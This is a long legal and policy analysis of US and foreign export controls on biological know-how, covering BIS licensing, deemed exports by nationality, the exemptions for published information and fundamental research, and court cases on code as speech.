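BIS treats handling a pathogen separately from explaining how to grow it. A foreign scientist can work with a live culture every day without receiving an export, provided that colleagues share only public methods or findings from fundamental research. Other American rules govern who may possess dangerous pathogens inside the country. The exemption for fundamental research does not cover sending a vial of the culture to a laboratory in the scientist's home country.

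One of BIS's quiz answers appears to contain a slip. The question is whether a foreign national who works with a listed pathogen needs a deemed export licence. BIS correctly answers no if the technology comes from fundamental research or is not development or production technology. It then answers yes if the technology is development or production technology "and it is during fundamental research". That contradicts section 734.8(a) of the EAR. BIS's summary of that section, earlier in the document, says that technology that arises during or results from fundamental research is outside the rules if the researchers intend to publish it.

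The most likely explanation is that "not" is missing before "during". BIS may instead have meant controlled technology brought into a research project from outside, such as the company's proprietary method in the table, which can need a licence. But BIS does not draw that distinction in its answer. A university that followed the answer literally would apply for licences for research that does not need them under the regulation.

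### Lists of organisms and their alternatives

Each entry in this scheme controls an activity only in connection with a listed item. An unpublished method for growing the plague bacterium can therefore need a licence, while an equally secret method for growing baker's yeast normally does not. Sorting requests to an AI system by activity alone would follow only part of this scheme, because it would ignore the item involved.

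For pathogens, the other half is mostly a list of names. The US list of human and animal agents, 1C351, has 59 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 22 for toxins and two for fungi. It generally applies regardless of quantity, and it still covers a weakened strain even if the separate US rules on possessing dangerous pathogens exempt that strain. A name is easy to check, but it covers harmless members of a species as well as deadly ones.

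The COVID-19 pandemic exposed a different weakness. Millett and Rutten (2020) explain in *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls* that the American, British and Australia Group lists all name "severe acute respiratory syndrome-related coronavirus". The drafters wanted to cover the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, but it is unclear whether they also wanted to cover its relatives. In March 2020 the international committee that names viruses placed SARS-CoV-2, the cause of COVID-19, in that category, so the wording of the lists apparently made it a controlled agent.

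BIS issued guidance that the virus was not a listed agent. British officials told Millett and Rutten the same in writing but had not included it in their public guidance. The Australia Group made no public statement. Researchers elsewhere had to guess, at a time when laboratories were sending samples and synthetic genes around the world to develop tests and vaccines. The same doubt affected know-how, because 1E001 and its foreign equivalents refer back to the list. Without BIS's guidance, an American laboratory could not have been sure whether its unpublished method for growing the virus was production technology for a listed agent.

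The problem was made worse because the lists also cover any gene "specific to" a listed virus. Millett and Rutten calculate that the genome of SARS-CoV-2 is about 85% similar to that of the 2003 virus, but that several of its genes and proteins are more than 90% identical to their counterparts. Some parts of the virus might therefore have been controlled even if the whole virus was not. Diagnostic kits routinely contain fragments of viral DNA as a control sample, so a COVID-19 test could conceivably have needed an export licence.

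More than six years later, the eCFR text of August 2026 still names the SARS-related coronavirus but not SARS-CoV-2, so a reader with only the American list would reach the opposite answer from BIS. Millett and Rutten also reported that the United States had added *Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis*, a different bacterium that also causes anthrax, to its control list, but 1C351 does not name it now. They may have been thinking of the separate American list that governs possession of dangerous pathogens.

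Millett and Rutten propose tidying up the names on the list immediately and consider three other ways of writing it. A disease-based list would cover any agent that causes a listed disease, such as SARS or anthrax. It would include both bacteria that cause anthrax but not SARS-CoV-2, since COVID-19 is clinically different from SARS. But someone would have to define each disease by its symptoms, and nobody can be sure what disease a new agent causes until it has infected a person or an animal.

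A sequence-based list would cover genetic material that is similar enough to a reference sequence. Companies that make DNA to order already convert the official lists into databases and screen orders against them, but each decides for itself how to handle near matches. A common official database would help them a great deal, but it is difficult to choose the similarity cut-off. If the cut-off were 80% similarity to the 2003 SARS virus, SARS-CoV-2 would be on the list. Raising it to 90% would exclude the virus as a whole but still include some of its genes.

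Millett and Rutten ultimately aim for a list based on biological function. The anthrax bacterium attracted weapons programmes because it makes a particular toxin and forms hardy spores. A function-based list would name properties like these, whichever organism has them. It could therefore cover a dangerous organism that is not currently listed by name and exempt a harmless one that is.

Parts of the American list already define controlled items by the harm they can do. The list defines dangerous bird flu viruses partly by how many chickens they kill in a laboratory test. Under the entry for genetic elements, 1C353, a gene from a listed bacterium or fungus is controlled only if it is a significant health hazard or could "endow or enhance pathogenicity", meaning an organism's capacity to be used to cause disease deliberately. Any gene specific to a listed virus is controlled whatever it does,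 which is why fragments of SARS-CoV-2 caused so much trouble. Applying the same test to viral genes would be a modest change and would probably remove controls from many of the fragments in diagnostic kits.

The equipment list defines almost every item by its capability. In December 2024, BIS added automated peptide synthesizers, which build short proteins, after advances that Curtin and colleagues link to the length of listed protein toxins. The entry covers any such machine above a certain scale, regardless of manufacturer or model. This works because the maker knows the machine's scale. Pathogens have no comparable specifications, and scientists objected to the ITAR's function test in 2016 because they do not normally measure the properties it depends on.

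When controls list items by name, experts judge function once, as they write the list, and exporters only have to look up the name. Before adding an item, the Australia Group considers whether anyone has sought it for a weapon, whether it has significant potential for use in one, whether a control would hinder proliferation, and whether the control would be practical to enforce. A purely function-based list would leave the judgement about function to each laboratory, and two careful laboratories might disagree.

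A list based on function would not have solved the problem of 2020 either. SARS-CoV-2 spreads easily and kills people, so the list might well have included it, and researchers would have faced the same licensing delays with weaker grounds for objecting. Millett and Rutten's strongest objection to controlling the virus was that it was already widely available and research on it was urgent. That objection calls for a quick way to suspend a control or speed up licences during an outbreak, which governments could add to any kind of list.

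## When sharing knowledge counts as an export

Controlled know-how needs a licence only when someone exports it. Under American rules, a researcher can export a method by explaining it to a foreign national in the same laboratory.

The EAR definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*. Leaving aside a clause on spacecraft, an export is either of the following:

- an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner;
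- the release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is a deemed export.

The deemed-export clause covers source code, the form in which programmers write a program. It leaves out object code, the form that a computer runs, presumably because running a program teaches a user little about how to write it.

People release technology by exchanging it with a foreign person orally or in writing, or by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it. Berkeley Lab's *Export Classifications*, a compliance page from a US national laboratory, gives open laboratories, unpublished lab notes and research meetings as everyday examples. It also treats visual access as an export under the ITAR. That is stricter than the regulation, which requires the inspection to reveal technical data, but a compliance office has good reason to err on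 the strict side.

It is less clear whether applying expertise counts as an export. The older definition of release in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) included using expertise abroad that was gained in the United States, so a consultant who used American training to fix a foreign plant could release technology without explaining anything. The current definition omits this provision, so applying expertise now seems to count only if the recipient learns something from it. But BIS guidance on chemical research still lists applying personal knowledge to a particular situation as a way of transferring technology, so a cautious consultant would ask before travelling.

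The ITAR definition, printed in the Federal Register (2022), has the same structure, with "technical data" in place of "technology". It also counts performing a defense service for a foreign person anywhere as an export, so it clearly covers expert help given without explaining anything.

### Whose nationality counts

Both sets of rules exclude lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and "protected individuals" from the definition of "foreign person". Protected individuals include US citizens, refugees and people who have received asylum. The category comes from the part of immigration law that forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status. The drafters probably borrowed it because employers would otherwise have to hire these people on equal terms and then keep them away from the work. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum have also made the United States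 their home, which arguably makes them less likely to take the knowledge elsewhere.

The exclusion depends on immigration status. Sharing an unpublished method with a Brazilian scientist on a work visa may require a licence, but that requirement ends the day she gets a green card, even though her trustworthiness has not changed.

For everyone else, the EAR treat a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If someone's status is uncertain, for instance because of possible links to a missile programme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* advises employers to ask the agency, which looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties to determine where the person's stronger ties lie. The ITAR treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident.

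### Licensing by country

A deemed export under the EAR needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the recipient's home country would need one. For biological technology, that usually depends on which of two columns on the country chart applies. Column 1 requires a licence for every destination, including Canada, while Column 2 exempts members of the Australia Group.

Until December 2023, technology for growing listed pathogens was in Column 1, so an American laboratory needed a licence to share an unpublished method for growing the plague bacterium with a Canadian. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) moved the listed pathogens, nearly all the listed toxins and the related technology to Column 2. Ricin and saxitoxin stayed in Column 1 because of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

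In 2021 the agency approved about 1,000 applications to export these items to Australia Group members and refused none. It argued that members have effective controls of their own and that its officials could spend the time saved on riskier destinations. A licence requirement that leads to no refusals is hard to defend, but these figures do not prove that it was useless. Exporters with doubtful customers may never have applied, and officials can attach conditions to licences they grant. The agency also presented the change as recognition of allies' support against Russia, so it favoured these countries partly for reasons of foreign policy, not only because the risk of diversion was low.

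The change also affected who may learn what inside American laboratories. The table compares five people in the same laboratory, assuming that no exemption applies and that nobody intends to use the knowledge for weapons or is on a list of forbidden recipients.

| Recipient | Unpublished method for growing the plague bacterium | Unpublished method for producing ricin | ITAR technical data on a weaponised strain |
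|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Free | Free | Free |
| Brazilian with a green card | Free | Free | Free |
| Syrian refugee | Free | Free | Free |
| German on a work visa | Free | Licence | Approval |
| Brazilian on a work visa | Licence | Licence | Approval |

The last column is the same for the German and the Brazilian because the ITAR have no equivalent of the country chart. The newest exemption, which lets approved companies and agencies in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States exchange many defense articles without licences, still excludes controlled information about biological agents. The U.S. Department of State finalized the exemption in December 2025 but, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), did not shorten the list of excluded technologies.

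### Four cases

Suppose the German and the Brazilian in the table join a high-containment laboratory as postdocs. Under BIS's guidance, neither entering the laboratory nor handling a listed pathogen is an export. But if a colleague at a group meeting presents an unpublished culture method from a project whose sponsor forbids publication, the German may listen, while the laboratory needs a licence before the Brazilian can. Because the two share a bench, the head of the laboratory has to get the licence first or keep the method out of ordinary conversation.

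An engineer in Boston emails production instructions to an office mailing list, which can easily include people the export rules treat differently. Sending the email to a colleague in Chicago is not an export if the colleague is a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual. The engineer's own nationality makes no difference. If the colleague is in Chicago on a work visa, the same email is a deemed export to her home country. If an American colleague opens it on a laptop in São Paulo, it is an ordinary export because the technology has left the United States.

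**A company stores an encrypted file abroad.** Under the EAR, this is not an export if the file is unclassified, the encryption meets a US government standard or is equally effective, and nobody deliberately stores the file in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The encryption must also be end-to-end, with no third party holding the key, so a cloud service that can decrypt its customers' files would not qualify. If the sender knows that sharing the password would lead to an unauthorised release, sharing it needs the same permission as sharing the contents.

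The State Department adopted a similar rule for technical data in an interim final rule in the Federal Register (2019). In the current ITAR text, eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the rule does not cover files that someone sends to or from a proscribed country. These provisions fit the idea of release well, because nobody learns anything from an unreadable file on a foreign server.

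In an example the law firm WSGR gave in February 2022, a citizen of Haiti later becomes a citizen of Canada. The EAR normally goes by a person's most recent citizenship, so she counts as Canadian and a laboratory can share most pathogen technology with her without a licence. Under the ITAR she counts as both Canadian and Haitian. If she had become Canadian first and Haitian later, she would normally count as Haitian under the EAR and the laboratory would need a licence, even if she had lived in Toronto all her life.

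The ITAR count past citizenships as well as current ones, so renouncing her Haitian citizenship would not help. In 2022, the State Department proposed counting only current citizenships. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, the department had concluded that a release to someone should not automatically count as an export to a country where they were once a citizen. A later version of the regulations, reproduced by Lexaris, still has the old wording.

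### Technology control plans

A laboratory where only some employees may learn a method needs a way to keep it from the others. A technology control plan is the laboratory's written scheme for doing so. In guidelines included in *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks applicants for a deemed-export licence to describe how they will prevent unauthorised access.

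The plan is one part of a fairly intrusive application. The employer must also submit a résumé giving the worker's place of birth, education, past jobs and military service, and explain any gaps. It must specify where the worker will work and what they will do with the technology; "for research purposes" is too vague. The agency's policy is to approve the application if its rules would allow an export to the worker's home country, the risk of diversion is acceptable and the employer agrees to the conditions.

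Under the standard conditions, the employer may release only the minimum technology the worker needs for the job, and only for up to two years. The worker signs a statement promising not to pass the technology on without first getting any required permission. The employer also writes procedures for limiting access and records changes in the worker's visa status.

A biology laboratory's plan might call for restricting a shared folder, moving certain experiments to a separate room and holding some meetings without the whole group. These measures work much better for documents than for the working knowledge colleagues pick up by watching each other. An AI company that hires foreign experts to test a model on controlled biology may need similar measures.

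### How other countries treat foreigners at home

The United Kingdom and the European Union mostly control knowledge when it leaves their territory. British law covers transfers of listed technology out of the country, but a transfer within the country needs a licence only if the sender knows of a link to weapons of mass destruction abroad or officials have warned of one. Britain screens foreign nationals mainly through its immigration system, where the Academic Technology Approval Scheme vets students and researchers from many countries before they start work in sensitive subjects.

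The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation defines an export of technology as sending it, or making it available electronically, to someone outside the EU. Describing a document over the telephone can count as an export. A separate control can apply when someone in the EU gives technical assistance to a visitor who lives outside the EU, if the assistance has a weapons-related purpose.

Japan controls transfers of technology abroad and to non-residents inside the country. A foreigner normally becomes a resident after six months there or on taking a job with a Japanese employer. Since May 2022, Japan has also required licences for sharing controlled technology with residents who are under strong foreign influence, for example because a foreign government employs them or provides much of their income. Japanese citizens can fall into this group. The American deemed-export rule would not cover sharing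 technology with a green card holder who was secretly on a foreign government's payroll. The Japanese test targets the risk more directly, but employers have to ask awkward questions to apply it.

Australia has moved towards the American model and now controls technology transfers by the recipient's nationality as well as by whether they cross the border. Sanders (2024), in *Australia's defense export control regime and critical technologies*, writes that a 2018 review found the country's legislation no longer fit for purpose, and that in 2023 the United States was proposing to relax its own controls on Australia. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 then made it an offence to supply controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit, with exceptions for citizens of listed trusted countries and for fundamental research.

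### Nationality as a proxy for risk

The American dispute over nationality began in 2004, when the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that controls on deemed exports were weak and proposed tightening them by basing licence requirements on a person's country of birth. COGR, an association of research universities, replied in its *Comment letter on Department of Commerce recommendations on deemed export controls* that the inspector general had no evidence that visa screening and the classification of secret work were failing. According to FreightWaves' *Committee begins tackling U.S. deemed export policy*, BIS withdrew its proposed rule after a backlash from companies and universities, and set up a committee of 12 outsiders.

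That committee, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, published *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* in 2007. It mainly concluded that the system "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose" and that the government should replace it (quoted in beSpacific's *Final Report of the Deemed Export Advisory Committee*). The committee blamed the free flow of information, the mobility of people, the growth of other economies and the changing character of threats.

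The committee wanted the government to protect fewer technologies but protect them better, with "higher fences", as Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* reported. The committee also recommended an overall assessment of each person's probable ties to a country, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security. That suggests it thought a person's latest citizenship was not enough information, and its proposal would probably have required employers to find out more. In a letter publicised by the NFTC (2008), a trade association, twelve business groups questioned whether the recommendations were practical.

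The government accepted part of the criticism. In February 2008, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rules should keep sensitive technology from adversaries while ensuring that the American economy remained the most innovative in the world. The bureau created a standing committee on emerging technology and research. That May, its *Request for Public Comments on Deemed Export Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2008) asked whether to narrow the range of technologies covered and adopt wider criteria for a person's ties. The December 2023 change partly narrowed the range for biology. In the April 2026 text of the EAR, the basic test is still a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

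Nationality has some merit as a first screen. An employer can check a passport in a minute, and a government that wants a weapon may well be able to put pressure on its citizens abroad. Nationality also determines only who needs a licence, and officials then look at the individual. But it is a poor measure of the danger from terrorists or lone individuals, a danger that was part of the Australia Group's reason for controlling knowledge in 2002. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to an American scientist at an Army laboratory, and no deemed-export rule would have applied to him. WSGR also points out that a European company that asks its staff about their citizenship to comply with the ITAR may break local anti-discrimination law.

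American regulators already use a better test for some foreign companies that have permission to receive controlled technology. Under the EAR, such a company can share the technology with certain employees from third countries after screening them for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo. Nationality alone does not rule anyone out. The employees must be permanent and regular staff and sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company must keep its screening records for at least five years. Someone who answers questions from strangers cannot meet these requirements, because they depend on the regular contact an employer has with its staff.

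## The exemption for published information

An American laboratory does not need to check a recipient's nationality before sharing a method from a journal article. With few exceptions, the Australia Group's lists, the EAR and the ITAR all exempt public information, regardless of who receives it or which organism it concerns. This exemption probably keeps more biological information free of controls than any other part of the rules, so the definition of "public" matters a great deal.

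### Three tests

The Australia Group has the shortest test. Technology is "in the public domain" once someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a textbook qualifies even though readers may not copy and sell it. A report given to clients under a confidentiality agreement does not qualify, no matter how many clients receive it.

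The EAR define "published" information in almost the same words but add examples of how the public might get it. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists open subscriptions, libraries, conferences and websites, and introduces them with "such as", so other routes count too. A manuscript is also "published" once its author sends it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, as long as the author intends the information to become public if the paper is accepted.

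The ITAR's test for the "public domain" depends on the channel. The Second Circuit's *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), a federal appeals court's ruling on a law firm's plan to republish military technical data, sets out eight channels:

- newsstands and bookstores;
- subscriptions open to anyone;
- periodicals with second-class mailing privileges, an old American postal rate;
- libraries open to the public;
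- patents;
- open conferences in the United States;
- public releases that a government agency has approved;
- fundamental research at American universities.

The list does not include the internet. According to BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS and the State Department proposed new definitions on the same day in June 2015, partly to bring their two sets of rules closer together. BIS adopted its new definition of "published" a year later, but the State Department never adopted its counterpart.

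The table applies all three tests to the same documents. Of the two American tests, the EAR's matters in practice for information about ordinary pathogens, and the ITAR's for information about weaponised ones.

| Document | Australia Group | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article in a journal that anyone can buy | Public | Public | Public |
| Company's manuscript, under review at a journal | Not public | Public | Not public |
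| Method posted only on a personal website | Public | Public | Probably not public |
| Paper handed out freely at an open conference in Berlin | Public | Public | Not public through this channel |
| Report for clients who promise secrecy | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Biologists are most likely to break export controls unknowingly when they share an unpublished manuscript. HEECA's *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022), a guide for British universities, warns that intending to publish data does not put it in the public domain, and that sending controlled technology abroad before publication may break the law. A British scientist could therefore need a licence to email a draft to a co-author in Brazil, although an American scientist with the same draft would not. Separate exemptions for research may still cover the British scientist.

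### The case for the exemption

One of the three premises of the argument for exempting public information from controls is that controlling it would be futile. A weapons programme can subscribe to the same journals as a vaccine company, so a licence requirement would mostly burden people who obey the law. This is convincing for a standard textbook but less so for a paper that almost nobody has read. A government lawyer in the Stagg case argued that moving information from an obscure journal to the internet increases the danger that foreigners will get it. That is surely true, but under all three tests information is either available or not, with no degrees in between.

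Another premise is that open science is valuable. Researchers find each other's mistakes by reading each other's methods, and people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests rely on many of the same findings that someone trying to make a weapon would use. This supports a general policy of openness, but it does not show that every publication does more good than harm.

The remaining premise is specific to the United States, where courts applying free-speech law are reluctant to allow prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They expect any such system to have safeguards against abuse, and the ITAR have few. The State Department can refuse a licence whenever it considers refusal "otherwise advisable", and the ordinary statute for challenging agency decisions in court does not apply.

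The ITAR once required approval before publication. According to the first ruling in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), the State Department repealed that requirement in December 1984, after the Justice Department and the House of Representatives concluded that it was unconstitutional.

The exemption also makes the remaining controls easier to defend in court. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the ITAR's licensing of technical data, partly because the rules exempt published scholarly work. If a government abolished the exemption to control more information, courts might strike down the controls entirely.

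These premises support a freedom to repeat what is already public better than a freedom to publish something for the first time. Controlling a secret method is not futile, because outsiders don't have it yet. But the EAR appear to grant both freedoms. A company that needs a licence to email a colleague in Brazil its unpublished method for growing the plague bacterium can apparently publish that method online without one.

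The State Department takes the opposite view of technical data under the ITAR. Its proposal, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), would have stated that data released without authorisation is not in the public domain, which the department said was already the law. In 2019 the trial judge in the Stagg case disagreed about data that anyone can already find through one of the eight channels, but agreed that uploading controlled data to the open internet is an export.

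### Encryption code and gun files

Two long disputes have tested how far free-speech law limits export controls on information. The first began when Daniel Bernstein, an academic, objected to needing an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption method. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that source code, as cryptographers used it, was a form of expression and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

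The ruling is the best-known judgment against an export control on information, but it is not binding precedent. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, then dropped the rehearing as moot. The government had meanwhile relaxed its encryption rules. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, ruling for another professor, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules were lawful. The EAR's exemption still excludes some published encryption software.

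The second dispute concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that distributes computer files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol. The company sued to stop the State Department from treating the files as technical data under the ITAR. The Fifth Circuit (2016) refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, because the trial judge had found that national security outweighed the company's interest. The court did not decide whether the rules violated the First Amendment.

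The State Department settled with the company in 2018. New Jersey then made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to the law-journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). In 2020, the federal government amended the EAR's definition of "published" to keep some gun files under control even after someone posts them on the internet. The amendment covers files that are ready to go into a machine that will make a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver.

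Defense Distributed challenged the New Jersey law and lost in February 2026. The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Courts must consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and any ideas it conveys. The company had not explained its files well enough for the judges to apply this test, so they did not decide whether gun files are speech or, if they are, whether a state may restrict them.

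Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts disagree about whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness to be covered. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but it filed its opposition on 25 November 2026 after the Court asked for a response, according to the petition's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case. Even if they do, they might not settle the question about speech, because the petition also raises the procedural question of whether a court in Texas should have handled the case.

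None of these courts considered biology, but one of the Third Circuit's comparisons helps predict how judges might treat it. Earlier courts had refused First Amendment coverage to aeronautical charts, which pilots use much like a compass, while describing a book about mushrooms as "pure thought and expression". A written protocol for growing a bacterium resembles the mushroom book, since a person has to read and understand it. A file that makes a DNA synthesizer build a gene is closer to the chart. The government would therefore probably find the protocol harder to restrict than the file, even if the protocol would help a novice more.

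### An old thesis, a deleted page and an unwritten trick

Suppose a 1974 doctoral thesis describes how to dry a listed bacterium, and the only copy is in a university library. If the public can read it there, the thesis passes all three tests, even if nobody has opened it in decades. It would fail all three if the only copy were in a professor's locked cabinet. The danger may be nearly the same in both cases, but an exporter can find out only whether the library is open to the public, not how many weapons programmes have read the thesis.

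A deleted web page is harder to classify. The Australia Group's test and the EAR's both cover information that someone "has" made available, which suggests that information stays public once published. The ITAR's wording, as the Second Circuit quotes it, covers information that "is" generally accessible, so information could arguably lose its exemption when the last public copy disappears. One argument for the exemption is that controlling public information is futile. That argument no longer applies if every copy is gone, but nobody can be sure of that, because web archives and strangers may have kept some. An exporter who relies on a web page would be wise to save a dated copy.

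Technical data on a web page may also never have qualified for the ITAR's exemption. The State Department argued in the Stagg case that only printed material in physical libraries and bookstores counts. The trial judge rejected that view in 2019 and held that a library can exist entirely online, but she refused to treat the whole internet as one, partly because anyone could then exempt leaked military data by posting it. On her reading, a well-run online archive of scientific papers would probably qualify and a personal blog would not. The appeals court later vacated her judgment, so her reading may persuade other courts but does not bind anyone.

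Suppose everyone who grows a certain listed bacterium knows to change one step in the standard recipe, but nobody has ever written this down. The fact fails all three tests because the public cannot get it, even though the specialists all know it.

A scientist could easily free the unwritten step from control under the EAR by mentioning it in a talk at an open conference or teaching it in a listed university course. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists instruction in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory as free from the EAR. Until someone does this, a scientist who explains the step to a foreign colleague may need a licence. The tests therefore leave unwritten laboratory skill under control more often than written theory, although nobody seems to have designed them to do so. This is arguably good for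 security, since a person with only the published recipe may fail without the unwritten step.

### Compiling public facts into a guide

A consultant reads thirty papers, theses and patents about a listed bacterium, selects steps that work together, puts them in order in a single guide and sends it to a foreign client. The guide is unpublished, though every fact in it is public. Has the consultant created new controlled technology?

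The definitions of "in the public domain" and "published" do not mention compilations. The closest guidance comes from the ITAR and the Stagg case. In 2013 the State Department said that anyone who combines public data and applies it to a defense article will usually either draw on proprietary information or end up with a collection that is no longer public. Stagg, a law firm that specialises in export controls, sued in 2015 because it feared prosecution if it combined and modified public data as examples in free training materials.

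When the case first reached the appeals court, the government's lawyer refused to promise that the State Department would not prosecute people for republishing data that had become public without the department's approval. The department later said on its website that nobody needs approval to republish information from printed books, newspapers and journals, but did not mention compilations there.

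The trial judge ruled in 2019 that combining or modifying public data does not by itself make it controlled. In 2020 the Second Circuit agreed that the firm's plans did not need a licence. It then dismissed the case because the firm was no longer at risk, without deciding whether the licensing rules are constitutional.

A guide is therefore not controlled merely because it is a compilation. But if the consultant adds a note, based on their own unpublished experiments, that one recipe fails unless the culture is cooled first, that note is new information and can be controlled even though everything around it is public. Whether selection alone adds information is harder to settle. A consultant who includes one method and leaves out nine that fail tells the client which one works, even if every sentence in the guide is already public. The most defensible reading is that the selection is not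 controlled if a careful reader of the public sources could have made it, and is potentially controlled if it rests on unpublished tests, though no court has confirmed this.

There is a good argument for treating the whole guide as controlled. Finding the sources, resolving their contradictions and putting the steps in order may take an expert months, and the guide saves the client that time. US secrecy rules already allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not.

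The argument against controlling compilations of public information is that most scientific writing is compilation. Textbooks and review articles select and order public facts and identify which methods work. If that were enough to create controlled technology, scientists would need legal advice before sending a literature review to a colleague abroad, and nobody could say how many sources or how much editing makes a guide dangerous. Secrecy rules avoid this problem because they apply mainly to the government's own information and the people it has cleared to see it.

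The second argument is stronger as a reason not to require a licence for every compilation, but it does not show that compiling is harmless. Oddly, if the guide contains the consultant's unpublished findings, the EAR may require a licence to send it to one client but apparently not to post it for everyone. The compilation problem becomes much larger when an AI model can combine thousands of public sources on request.

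### The objection from harm

The most serious complaint about the exemption is that it considers whether information is available but not how harmful it is. An unpublished technique that slightly improves the yield of a listed bacterium may need a licence, while a published method for making a pathogen spread more easily does not. Under the EAR, researchers who develop the more dangerous method can remove it from control by publishing it. The premise that controlling published information is futile does not answer this complaint, because the most important decision comes before publication, when control could still work.

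Defenders of the exemption reply that, under export control law, the government would decide which information is too harmful to publish. Scientists would need approval from officials who might be cautious, badly informed or embarrassed by the findings. The Stagg case suggests this worry is realistic. After 1984, the State Department had no formal power to approve publications, yet it still deterred a law firm from publishing training materials about the department's own rules.

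This reply is a convincing objection to having officials review papers one at a time, but it does not oblige anyone to help spread public information. The First Amendment restricts governments, so a journal editor who rejects a paper as too dangerous, or a consultant who declines to write the guide, is not imposing a prior restraint. Either may misjudge the risk and hold back useful science, but the author can go to another journal and the client to another consultant.

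The reply is also weaker against a narrow exception that the government writes into the rules in advance. The exception for gun files depends on whether a file is ready for a machine that will make a gun. An engineer can check this, so officials do not have to judge how much harm each file could do. The restrictions have not stopped all distribution. According to the Third Circuit, Defense Distributed resumed publishing its files in 2020, but it now screens the people who request them and refuses anyone outside the United States.

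A similar exception for biology could cover files ready for a DNA synthesizer that would produce a working form of a listed virus. As of August 2026, the EAR's definition of "published" had no such exception. Adding one would leave papers and protocols unrestricted, so it would do little to restrict dangerous methods described in ordinary prose.

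## The exemption for research and the H5N1 papers

Laboratory results usually stay unpublished for months or years, and scientists discuss them with foreign colleagues in the meantime. The exemption for published information does little to protect those conversations, so export rules have another exemption for research. The American exemption depends on whether the scientists are free to publish and intend to, while the Australia Group and the European Union base theirs on the purpose of the research. In 2012 the Dutch government required a virologist to get an export licence before he sent a paper to a journal, but American officials did not require one for a very similar paper from Wisconsin.

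### Two definitions of protected research

The American term "fundamental research" means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Section 734.8 of the EAR, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), exempts technology that arises from such research if the researchers intend to publish it. The section does not limit the purpose of the work. A university team that looks for a cheaper way to produce a listed toxin is doing applied research by ordinary standards, but its findings are exempt as long as it plans to publish them.

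The Australia Group and the EU exempt "basic scientific research", which is experimental or theoretical work done principally to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The toxin team's work would not qualify, since a cheaper process is a practical aim. A company scientist's work on how a listed virus enters cells, done purely to understand it, would qualify even if the company planned to keep the results secret, although that secrecy would rule out the exemption under the EAR.

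Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, traces the European wording to the Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook for surveys of research spending. The distinction suits surveys, where misclassifying a few projects does little harm, but a scientist who misjudges it under export law may commit a crime. The manual also has a category for "oriented" basic research, which scientists expect will help solve a known or future problem. Research on how flu spreads seems to fit that description well, but the export definition has no such category.

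Charatsis also cites interviews with 49 scientists and policymakers about what basic research is. One participant asked how anyone could walk into a laboratory and tell whether its research was basic. Some governments have largely avoided the question. According to Charatsis, Germany and the United Kingdom applied the exemption by separating publicly available research from proprietary research, much as the United States does. The same European text could therefore exempt a project in Germany but not in the Netherlands.

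### The 1985 directive

The American approach comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985, after officials had spent several years trying to keep unclassified research from Soviet scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that, under this policy, the results of fundamental research should be widely available, and the government should classify them in the rare case where it needs to restrict them. The directive allows other restrictions only where a statute provides for them. Its definition of fundamental research includes both basic and applied research, and the EAR used almost the same definition until BIS shortened it in 2016.

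Defenders of the directive accept that adversaries will sometimes benefit from open research, but argue that American science, and so American security, gains more from openness than it loses. The argument is harder to make in biology than in most fields. Officials can classify a project in advance if they know what it will produce, but a virologist may not know that until the end, when students and visitors in the laboratory know it too. The Congressional Research Service adds that technical advances have made biological experiments easier to reproduce, which raises the question of whether classification is still the right standard.

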